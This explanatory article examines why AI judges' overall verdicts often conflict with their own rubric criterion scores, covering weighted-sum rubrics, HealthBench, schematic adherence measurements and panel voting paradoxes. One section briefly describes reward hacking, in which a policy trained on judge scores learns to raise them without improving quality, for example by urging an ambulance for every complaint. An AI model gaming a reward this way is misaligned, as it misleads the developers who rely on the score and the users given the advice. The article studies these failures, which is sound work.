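# When an AI judge's overall verdict disagrees with its own rubric scores

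## AI judges and their two kinds of score

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A developer gives the judge a question, a model's answer, and grading instructions, and the judge returns a grade. Developers use these grades to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

An AI judge's grade comes in two forms. A holistic verdict is a single judgment of the whole answer, such as "seven out of ten" or "answer A is better than answer B". Criterion scores each cover one item in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted. Each item is often marked simply as met or not met. Adding up the criterion scores gives a second overall score, which often disagrees with the holistic verdict even when the same model produced both. An answer can meet most of the criteria and get a poor verdict, or meet few and get a good one. Anyone relying on the judge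 then has to decide which score to trust, and that decision matters more once a model is being trained to increase one of them.

### Why use a model as a judge

A program can check a sum against the correct result or run code against tests, but most of what people ask chatbots, such as a letter of condolence or advice about a rash, has no answer key. Many different answers would do, and one answer can be good in one respect and bad in another. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using strong language models instead of people to rate chatbots, and found that the models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

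A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two. According to earlier work cited in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), comparisons track human preferences more closely. Scoring single answers scales more easily, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) points out, because scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120.

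Even without a rubric, the scores a judge gives to single answers can disagree with its choices between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5's scores took only about 20 distinct values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 directly compared tied answers where one really was better, it nearly always picked a winner, and its picks were right 78.5% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, which wasn't significant. It still picked winners when it had to choose, but its choices were often unstable. Forcing a judge to choose can therefore reveal small differences that its scores miss, but it can also produce a preference where there is no real difference.

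### The range of designs

Judge designs differ in how much of the rubric the judge gets, and in what turns the criteria into a single score.

| Design | What the judge gets | What it returns | What combines the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-free verdict | Question and answer | One rating, or a choice between two answers | The judge, using criteria nobody wrote down |
| Whole-rubric scoring | Question, answer, all criteria | One rating | The judge |
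| Criteria and verdict in one call | Question, answer, all criteria | A score per criterion and an overall verdict | The judge, for the verdict; a formula can also add up the scores |
| One call per criterion | Question, answer, one criterion at a time | Met or not met | A formula |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes short prompts for the first two designs. The rubric-free prompt requests a rating from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent", but does not define excellence. The judge still applies criteria, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls implicit, in contrast to a rubric's explicit criteria. A variant of this prompt adds a reference answer. The whole-rubric prompt keeps the 1-to-10 scale but lists the criteria and instructs the judge to consider them "holistically". The weights are given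 as words (essential, important, optional, pitfall), so the judge has to decide how many optional items make up for one essential one.

Asking for the criterion scores and the overall verdict in one call takes little more compute than asking for either alone. It also shows most directly when a judge disagrees with itself, since both appear in the same reply. But they aren't independent, because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and what it has already written affects what comes next. Scores on separate criteria can also bias each other through the halo effect, in which a general impression, or one criterion, influences the scores given to the others.

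To reduce that pull, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and has the judge write a short reason for each verdict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) needed 41,180 requests to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions this way, with a median of 12 criteria each. The judge is never asked to assess the answer as a whole, and the overall score is calculated from its verdicts on the individual criteria.

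### Adding up the criteria

The arithmetic is usually a weighted sum, known as additive aggregation. Let $w_j$ be the points attached to criterion $j$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer, and 0 if not. The score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The numerator is the points earned minus the penalties, and the denominator is the most points an answer could earn. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses this formula with weights between −10 and 10.

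Suppose a user writes that their 71-year-old mother has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. A model replies: "Have her sit down and rest. She can chew an aspirin if she isn't allergic. Try an indigestion tablet first, and call an ambulance if the pain is still there in an hour." A rubric for this question might have four items.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
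| Says to call emergency services immediately | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests chewing an aspirin, if she has no allergy | +4 | Met | 4 |
| Says to keep her seated and at rest | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −6 | Met (the fault is present) | −6 |

The points add up to 1, the positive weights to 17, and the score is 1/17, or about 0.06.

That figure depends on scoring conventions that vary between teams. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights and assume that pitfall items describe the good behavior. If the last item were reworded that way, as "does not suggest waiting", and given a weight of +6, the same answer and the same four findings would score 7/23, or about 0.30. Teams also treat negative totals differently. If the reply had left out the aspirin under the original wording, the sum would have been −3 and the score −0.18. *Safety-Preserving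 Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that the official HealthBench protocol lets a single conversation score below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework raises negative scores to zero.

It is also easy to give a rubric item's weight the wrong sign. Both of the sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain an item with a weight of −1. The medical item describes a fault (the answer "does not mention" a certain risk), so a bad answer meets it and loses a point. The chemistry item describes avoiding a certain assumption, so a good answer meets it and would lose a point in a literal weighted sum. The training runs used only positive weights, which corrects the chemistry item but makes the medical item reward the fault. A judge rating the whole answer can disregard a wrong sign, but a formula applies it as written.

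A sum is also compensatory, meaning that points from one criterion can make up for points missed on another. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of average rewards "scattered partial correctness". In their benchmark, *ClinConsensus*, which has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, an answer scores nothing until it meets 10 criteria and earns graded credit from there on. Every criterion still counts equally, so an answer can reach the threshold while missing the most important one.

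### From single ratings to rubrics

Rubrics come from education, where teachers have long distinguished a single overall mark from separate marks for separate qualities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes early evaluation as mostly holistic and includes MT-Bench, the 2023 benchmark behind the 80% figure, in that stage. Later work graded a few dimensions of quality separately, and then moved to what the survey calls atomic rubrics, in which each item is a yes-or-no question about the answer.

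HealthBench is the best-known example of the atomic kind. It appeared in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, a median of 11 per conversation, written by 262 physicians. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). GPT-4.1 grades each answer one criterion at a time. To check the grader, the benchmark's developers compared its grades with physicians' on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports scores of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the average physician, where 1 is perfect agreement. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on the same test, so a later model isn't necessarily a better grader. A second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks taken from clinicians' real chats. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both benchmarks among the evaluations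 the company uses to measure progress.

People hoped this change would, among other things, provide readable reasons for a score. A developer learns little from a 6 out of 10 but can see what to fix from a list of missed criteria. Separate judge calls provide these reasons, though Rao and Callison-Burch themselves caution that a model's explanation of its verdict is a rationalization written after the fact.

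Rubrics were also expected to make scores more consistent, but the evidence for this is mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply the same yes-or-no criteria to long research reports. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the items, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was much higher in Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which used open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, but the criteria don't seem to have been the reason. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the criteria removed but the official answer kept. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and the scores rose.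 The consistency therefore came mostly from having an official answer, and AI judges are usually used because there isn't one.

The third hope was for less bias toward style, especially length. Lin found no sign that the judges favored longer answers for their length. HealthBench scores, however, are sensitive enough to length that HealthBench Professional introduced a correction, with a deduction for every character beyond 2,000 and a bonus for shorter answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, and it reverses the ranking of two models. The medical model KMed-31B averages about 4,100 characters per answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1,700. Without the correction, KMed-31B leads by roughly 42 to 39; with it, KMed-31B trails by 25 to 41. Some of the uncorrected lead may be deserved, since a longer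 answer has room for more of what the physicians asked for. But the rubric doesn't account for a reader's preference for a short answer unless a physician wrote an item for it.

### How a score becomes a target

Errors in a score mislead the people who read it. If a developer uses the score to change a model's behavior, the errors affect that behavior too.

The strongest form of this is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. The judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats the cycle with new questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 rounds, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Rubric-based rewards beat rubric-free ratings there. Nothing in the process checks whether the judge was right. If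 the judge tends to give an extra point for a confident tone, the policy will drift toward a confident tone, even if nobody has noticed the tendency.

Best-of-n selection favors answers the judge scores highly, without any training. A model generates n answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and the system gives the user the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the selection stricter. Differences at the top of the scale matter most, but judges can be poor at telling those answers apart. In the experiment with tied scores, the highest-scoring answer shared its score with at least one other 99% of the time.

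In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people actually want. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system tested on HealthBench Professional, calls such benchmarks "technical proxies rather than clinical validation tools". A proxy can be quite accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when a model is optimized against it, because optimization tends to find answers that score higher than their quality warrants. In reward hacking, the measured score rises while the quality stays the same or falls. For example, a policy trained on many rubrics like the chest-pain one could learn to open every reply with an instruction to call an ambulance, even for a mild cold, if no criterion in the rubrics for mild complaints took points off for a false alarm.

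Even without training, an answer that meets more criteria doesn't necessarily give better advice. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their cases, and had other physicians grade them against the same rubrics. The answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A strict AI judge graded the study's 11 language models on the full benchmark, where they met between 40% and 52% of the criteria. The list itself seems a likelier explanation for much of this gap than better advice from the models, since thirty items reward an answer that covers many points, and physicians tend to write down what they think the patient needs.

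## When a mismatch is an error and when it is not

The physicians who answered the Chinese cases met only about a third of the criteria, yet their advice may have been sound. So a judge that gives a favorable verdict despite a low total isn't necessarily wrong. It may weight the criteria differently from the formula, or the answer may have a strength the rubric doesn't cover. The scores alone can't identify the cause of the conflict, but they do show how serious it is.

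### Three grades of inconsistency

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness and style, in that order, and separately picks the better of two answers three times.

| Grade of inconsistency | Judge prefers | Over | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from a formula | A: 5, 3, 3 | B: 3, 5, 5 | +2, −2, −2 |
| Shifting weights (with A over B) | D: 2, 4, 4 | C: 4, 2, 2 | −2, +2, +2 |
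| Dominance violation | F: 4, 4, 3 | E: 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, −1 |

If the formula is a plain average, A gets 3.67 and B gets 4.33, so choosing A departs from the formula, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the judge's own scores. A scores 3 and B scores 5 on both completeness and style, so the result depends only on correctness's share of the weight, $w$. A totals $5w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 2w$ and B totals $3w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 2w$, so A wins exactly when $w$ is more than one half. A judge that gives correctness 60% of the weight is coherent, and on a medical question its weights are arguably better than equal ones. Its choice is an error only if it was told to weight the criteria equally, or if people reading the verdict will assume that it did. Where a prompt gives the weights only in words, as Gunjal and colleagues' whole-rubric prompt does, there is no exact formula to depart from.

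Shifting weights are harder to excuse. Answer C leads D by two points on correctness and trails by two points on each of completeness and style, exactly as A did against B. Preferring A to B requires giving correctness more than half the total weight, while preferring D to C requires giving it less than half, so no fixed weights fit both choices. The conflict shows up only when someone looks at two or more comparisons together, and in a larger set it may take many. A general test is to subtract the rejected answer's scores from the preferred answer's for each choice. If some of these differences, with repeats allowed, add up to zero or less on every criterion, no set of non-negative weights fits all the choices. Otherwise, at least one set does. The differences for A over B and D over C add up to exactly zero on every criterion.

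The judge may still be following a sensible rule that isn't a weighted sum. For example, it might refuse to prefer any answer that scores below 3 on completeness, which would rule out C but not A. The steps of the scale may also be worth different amounts. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, points out that adding up scores assumes that each step is worth the same anywhere on the scale, which is hard to achieve or even test. If the last step, from mostly correct to fully correct, matters more than any other, then A deserves to win and C doesn't. So shifting weights show that the judge isn't using a weighted sum, but they don't show that it is confused.

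A dominance violation is much harder to justify. The judge prefers F to E, although F is no better on any criterion and worse on style. F can't win under any weights unless style counts against an answer, and giving style no weight would only produce a tie. Thresholds and uneven steps can't explain the preference either, as long as a higher score never makes an answer worse. With yes-or-no criteria, a dominance violation occurs when an answer meets every criterion its rival meets, plus one more, and still loses. Recognizing a violation doesn't require knowing the judge's weights. A judge can violate dominance on close pairs even if it has high schematic adherence, meaning that its criterion scores explain most of the variance in its overall verdicts.

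### Noise, order and missing criteria

A dominance violation in one run may be an accident. The same judge can give different answers to the same prompt, as GPT-4o-mini often did when it had to choose between similar answers. If a judge randomly picks the worse answer in 20% of runs, it will commit about 20 violations in a single pass over 100 pairs in which one answer dominates the other. If the tester runs each comparison five times and takes the majority verdict, only about 6 violations will remain. A stable inconsistency would remain after repetition. The criterion scores also vary between runs, so the tester has to repeat those too. If the developer has switched off the randomness in the model's replies, repeating the same prompt proves little, and rewording it slightly is a better test.

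Answer order can also produce a mismatch, because a judge comparing two answers may favor whichever comes first. Swapping the answers tests for this. If the judge still prefers the same position after the swap, its preference is not evidence of quality.

The order of the two kinds of score also matters, at least for people. In Singer and LeMahieu's *The Effect of Scoring Order* (2011), trained teachers scored the same 257 school essays on a six-point scale. Teachers who scored six separate traits first gave an average overall score of 3.00, compared with 2.77 for those who gave the overall score first and 2.79 for those who gave only an overall score. Only six teachers scored the traits first, so differences between the teachers may explain some of the gap. But the teachers' comments suggest that one kind of score influences the other. One teacher who had given the overall score first had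 to remind herself that "the scores did not have to match".

Agreement between the two scores can also mislead, especially when a judge gives both in one reply. Separate calls test agreement more fairly, but comparing average scores is not enough. Singer and LeMahieu had one group of teachers give only trait scores and another give only overall scores. The averages were almost identical (2.81 and 2.79), but that could happen even if the two methods disagreed on half the essays, as long as the differences cancelled out.

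A missing criterion is the hardest explanation to separate from a fault, because both produce a stable preference. Suppose answer E scores better than answer F but ends by mocking the user for asking, and no criterion covers rudeness. The judge will correctly prefer F in every run, whichever answer comes first. A tester can check the cause by deleting only the mocking sentence and running the comparison again. If the judge now prefers E, the rudeness was the cause. Removing bold headings from F could show in the same way that the judge preferred F for its formatting, so a person still has to decide whether the cause is legitimate. Asking the judge for its reasons is quicker, but they may be rationalizations.

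Sadler proposes testing a rubric as a whole by looking for work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The rubric covers quality well enough if nobody can find, adapt or write an example of either. He calls this test stringent, and few rubrics for open-ended questions are likely to pass it.

Asking several other models to settle a mismatch helps less than one might expect, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the value of a growing panel leveled off at the equivalent of 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. So if nine judges all prefer F, they may share one bias.

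### Consistent judges, inconsistent panel

A panel's overall verdict can also conflict with its rubric scores even when each judge's verdict matches that judge's own scores. Suppose three judges assess an answer that passes only if it is both correct and safe.

| | Correct? | Safe? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

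Each judge applies the rule correctly. A majority finds the answer correct and a majority finds it safe, but a majority also fails it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when a court must find both that a valid contract existed and that the defendant breached it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

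List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered procedures that turn members' judgments into group judgments, and required each procedure to accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike. The last condition means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No procedure that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its own judgments.

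Anyone running a panel therefore has to give something up, and the usual choice is to treat some propositions differently from others. The answer in the table passes if the panel votes only on the criteria and works out the result from those votes, but it fails if the panel votes only on the result. When an answer has to meet every criterion, voting on the result is never the more lenient method, because each judge who votes to pass has also said yes to every criterion. This is a reason to prefer it when letting a bad answer through would have serious consequences.

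A panel can also avoid inconsistency by requiring more than a majority. List and Pettit cite a result that a group's judgments on $k$ propositions stay consistent if each needs the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members. HealthBench's median of 11 criteria plus an overall verdict makes 12 propositions, so each would need the support of more than eleven twelfths of the judges, which means unanimity on any panel of up to 12. Under that rule, the panel will often reach no decision.

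Majority voting can also create a mismatch when a rubric adds up points. If a rubric has three equally weighted criteria and each of three judges marks a different one as missed, every judge gives the answer two thirds of the points, but a majority vote on each criterion gives it full marks. Averaging the judges' scores on each criterion avoids this, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums. In this example, each criterion gets two thirds of its points, and so does the total.

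How often this happens to real AI panels depends on how their members disagree. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models on each assertion it checks, and found that much of their disagreement came from some models being stricter than others, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strictest. The paradox can arise only when judges object to different things. If they differed only in strictness, the middle judge would be in the majority on every vote, and the panel would be as consistent as that judge.

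In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), AI jurors had to find the faulty steps in a piece of reasoning. Jurors can agree that an argument is faulty but cite different steps. Counting a step as faulty only when more than half of the jurors cited it gave the fewest false alarms, but it caught only 38% to 63% of the faults across four mixed panels.

A majority vote can also discard what one judge noticed. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three judges assessed claims against evidence and gave one-sided verdicts on 27 claims where the evidence conflicted. All three judges made the same mistake in 14 of these cases, but in the other 13 one judge flagged the conflict and was outvoted. Letting a single flag block a one-sided verdict raised the share of conflicts detected to 89%, but it reduced accuracy on clear-cut claims to 67%, compared with 78% for the comparison method.

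### What human markers do

Teachers faced this problem long before AI developers did, when choosing between marking each criterion separately (analytic marking) and marking the work as a whole (holistic marking). Sadler, an education researcher, gathered accounts of such mismatches from university teachers. Some work struck them as "brilliant" overall without being outstanding on each criterion, and other work did well on every criterion but seemed mediocre. He doesn't measure how often either happens. Many markers trust their overall impression and adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. The student then sees scores that agree with the grade but aren't the reason for it.

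Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, tested whether hiding the points would prevent this. Ten markers graded the same 30 mathematics exams by ticking items such as "curly bracket is missing", and on half of the questions they couldn't see what each item was worth. Ticking the missing-bracket item removed a third of the question's marks, and markers who could see that ticked it much less often. Hiding the points improved agreement between markers on three of the ten questions, worsened it on one, and made no significant difference to the exam as a whole. Agreement probably worsened on that one question, which was complicated, because markers could no longer use the total to catch their own mistakes. An AI judge that sees the weights while it scores the criteria could also let them influence its scores.

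When examiners leave the mismatch unresolved, it can decide who passes. *Enhancing Objective Structured Clinical Examinations through visualisation of checklist scores* describes a practical medical skills exam in which examiners fill in a checklist and give an overall rating. At one station, two students rated "Fail" overall had enough checklist points to pass. At another, some students rated "Good" failed. Examiners also differ in how they relate the two scores. In another such exam, analyzed in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, these differences accounted for 7% of the variation in scores, compared with 34% for examiners' general strictness. A formula that reproduces one examiner's overall grades may therefore fit another's badly.

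A whole department can misjudge how much each criterion counts in its own marking. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) examined 3,436 answers to essay questions at a British university, each with an overall mark and a level on seven criteria. The staff who designed the rubric expected critical thinking to account for 50% of the mark in the second year and 60% in the third. In a statistical model of the actual marks, it accounted for 32% and 31%, less than knowledge and understanding. Two criteria that were not supposed to count, sentence structure and scientific language, together had 9% of the influence.

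These percentages measure how useful each criterion was for predicting the mark, which is different from a weight in the formula. Several criteria rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which one a marker was responding to. A criterion on which most students score alike will also look unimportant, however much markers care about it. Still, the gap is large and the order of importance was stable. This shows that the marks didn't follow the intended weights, but not that any individual marker was incoherent.

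### The total or the whole impression

The main reason to trust the total is accountability. A student or developer can inspect each item, dispute it and recalculate the result, and the same weights apply to everyone. Some evidence suggests that breaking up the task also makes markers more consistent. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) found that teachers agreed exactly on a grade 66% of the time when they graded in stages, against 46% when they judged everything at once. But the study involved only 24 teachers grading four students, and the stages were separate assignments rather than separate criteria.

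In other fields, formulas also have a good record against experts. In the research that Sadler reviews, some formulas matched or beat expert judges, and replacing carefully fitted weights with equal or even random ones often did little harm. In other settings, the experts consistently won. Sadler objects to relying on this record because it comes largely from problems where an outcome, such as a later test result, eventually showed who was right. An essay has no such outcome. The total counts as the grade under the rules, and if the list of criteria is incomplete, the total will be wrong in the same way every time.

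Longer lists only partly solve this. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists and still didn't have them all. Criteria also affect one another in ways that a plain sum of scores can't express. For example, brevity is a virtue unless the answer leaves out a necessary warning, in which case it is a fault. Even six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations that could interact like this.

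A marker who judges an essay as a whole can consider things that a sum of rubric scores misses. For example, the marker can refuse to reward a polished essay that doesn't address the question, while a sum would still award points for the polish. A conjunctive rule, which sets a minimum score for every criterion, would also prevent this, but only if relevance is one of the criteria. Sadler concludes from such cases that holistic judgment, done properly, is more accurate because it takes more into account.

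That claim depends heavily on the condition "properly done," as he partly concedes. Research going back to the 1920s has found that holistic marks shift with the marker's fatigue, the quality of the previous essay and what the marker knows or assumes about the student. He sees little reason to think that criterion scores are immune. A holistic mark also doesn't show how much each quality counted toward it. The British department discovered what its markers were rewarding only by modeling thousands of marks, and then replaced holistic marking with a formula. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* objects that the supposed validity of holistic marking rests on theoretical argument and remains unsubstantiated.

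Both sides accept that the overall verdict reflects something the rubric total does not. They disagree about whether it is mostly quality or mostly bias, and the answer need not be the same for every task. The question is easier to investigate in an AI judge than in a teacher, because a model can grade the same essay a hundred times, with one sentence changed, and won't remember the earlier gradings if each one is a fresh call.

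## How far overall verdicts follow from criterion scores

The British department's method of modeling its marks also works on an AI judge. A tester collects many of the judge's replies, each with both criterion scores and an overall verdict, and checks how well the scores predict the verdict.

### Measuring schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned this check into a number, schematic adherence. Let $o_i$ be the judge's overall verdict on answer $i$, and let $f_{i1}, \ldots, f_{ik}$ be its scores on the $k$ criteria. The first step is a linear regression:

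$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The regression picks the weights $\beta_j$ that make the errors $\varepsilon_i$ as small as possible. These weights describe how the judge behaved, and they can differ from the weights in the rubric. A judge that gives style five times the weight of correctness can still have perfect adherence if it does so every time.

A second regression adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair:

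$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j} \beta_{jj} f_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_{ij} f_{il} + \varepsilon_i$$

The second regression adds the squares of the scores, so that one step of the scale can count for more than another, and the products of pairs of scores, so that one criterion can matter more when another is high. With five criteria, it has 20 terms instead of 5.

For each regression, $R^2$ compares the prediction errors with the overall spread of the verdicts:

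$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they predict no better than guessing the average. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two regressions' $R^2$ values. When both regressions use the same data, this is always the second value, because the first regression is a special case of the second.

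### Low adherence on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, the judge compared a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. In a single reply, it compared the two on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each should count for this question, and then gave an overall verdict. For each criterion and for the overall verdict, the judge chose one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 5.

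| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

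On average, the criterion scores left about 55% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained. Adding the scores' squares and products explained only another two to four percentage points, so the judges weren't following a simple rule about how criteria interact. Letting a judge reason before answering reduced the unexplained variance, but it was still more than half of the total.

The judges also barely distinguished between most criteria. Averaged across the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The judges did score conciseness differently from the other criteria, but it had little effect on their overall verdicts.

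These two findings are hard to reconcile. If scores for correctness, completeness and style rise and fall together, the verdict should be easy to predict however the judge weights them. One possible explanation is that the prompt told the judge to choose weights to suit each question, while the regression assumes the same weights throughout. Suppose a judge counts only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half. The regression will give each a weight of one half. If the two scores have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then $R^2$ is $(1+\rho)/2$. For uncorrelated criteria that is 0.5, even though the judge followed its rule perfectly. But at a correlation of 0.93 it is 0.965, so changing weights would account for very little of the unexplained variance. They could account for more if the 0.93 describes each model's average scores, because averaging over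 many questions makes criteria look more strongly correlated than they are on single answers.

Unreadable replies may also lower $R^2$. When the testers' software couldn't find a label in a reply, it recorded "no preference". This almost never happened with GPT-4o-mini, but it affected 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's labels in the runs without reasoning and a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety labels. If a random 15% of verdicts were replaced by the average verdict while the criterion scores stayed intact, $R^2$ would fall by 15% of its value. A tie can be far from the average verdict, which would lower $R^2$ more, perhaps by half in a bad case. Even doubled, DeepSeek-R1-32B's $R^2$ would be far below GPT-4o-mini's. In one of QwQ-32B's runs without reasoning, fewer than 1% of labels were unreadable, and the criteria still failed to explain about 60% of the variance. Most of the gap must therefore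 come from random variation in the verdicts or from factors outside the five criteria that influenced the judges. Adherence can't separate these two causes, but repeating each judgment several times would.

To produce its published ranking of models, Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and gives each model a single rating, much like a chess player's Elo rating. After this conversion, the linear regression explains 99.8% of the variance and the polynomial regression explains all of it. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ranking hides how incoherent the underlying verdicts are.

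Part of that jump comes from the arithmetic. Each model has only one rating, so a regression on the ratings had only about a dozen data points in the first set. A regression with 20 terms can fit a dozen points perfectly, whatever they are, and even five unrelated predictors would explain nearly half the variance by chance. Averaging over 500 questions also removes most random noise, which is a good reason to trust a ranking more than the individual verdicts behind it. But averaging doesn't remove a steady preference for something outside the rubric, and it helps much less when a developer uses single verdicts to pick an answer or train a model.

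The judges in this experiment are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the other two are small open models from a period when reasoning models were new. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses schematic adherence as one of its measures, but it quotes the 2025 range of 0.10 to 0.74 instead of testing newer judges. It also converts adherence into a sensitivity score, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, and interprets this as the fraction of variance due to "implicit bias". That overstates the problem, because the square root inflates the fraction and some of the unexplained variance is noise rather than bias. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variance is unexplained, but the score is 0.51.

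### High adherence elsewhere

Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, report much higher $R^2$ values, from 0.755 to 0.934, for four models tested with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Their lowest value is slightly above the best judge's on Arena-Hard Auto.

Several differences in design could produce this gap, and nobody has separated their effects by running both designs on the same judges. One difference is how much the judged responses vary in quality. A judge that rates essays of mixed quality uses much of the scale. On Arena-Hard Auto, a weak model loses to the baseline on most questions, so the verdicts vary less. The same amount of random error then makes up a larger share of the variance in the verdicts. If the error has a variance of 0.2, $R^2$ is 0.9 when the verdicts have a variance of 2, but only 0.6 when they have a variance of 0.5.

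The tasks differ too. Roughly the same criterion weights suit all the essays in one dataset, so a regression with fixed weights works well there. Arena-Hard Auto covers a wide range of questions, and its judges were told to adapt the weights.

The wording and structure of the rubric may matter most. In Bhat and Varma's data, the rubric's structure explained 38.4% of the variation in how judges combined the criteria, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. On that evidence, the Arena-Hard rubric would be a likelier reason than its judges for verdicts that depart from the criterion scores. But Feuer and colleagues kept the rubric fixed, and adherence still ranged from about 0.1 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Both results could be right, because the share of variation each factor explains depends on how much the rubrics and models in the study differ. If a study compares four models of similar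 ability, the choice of model will look unimportant.

Bhat and Varma don't find their high figures reassuring, because two other tests gave poor results. In the first, they ranked the traits by apparent influence on the overall score and compared this ranking with the one for human raters. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of traits the two rankings put in the same order and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Five traits make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.20 means the rankings agree on six pairs and disagree on four, which is barely better than chance.

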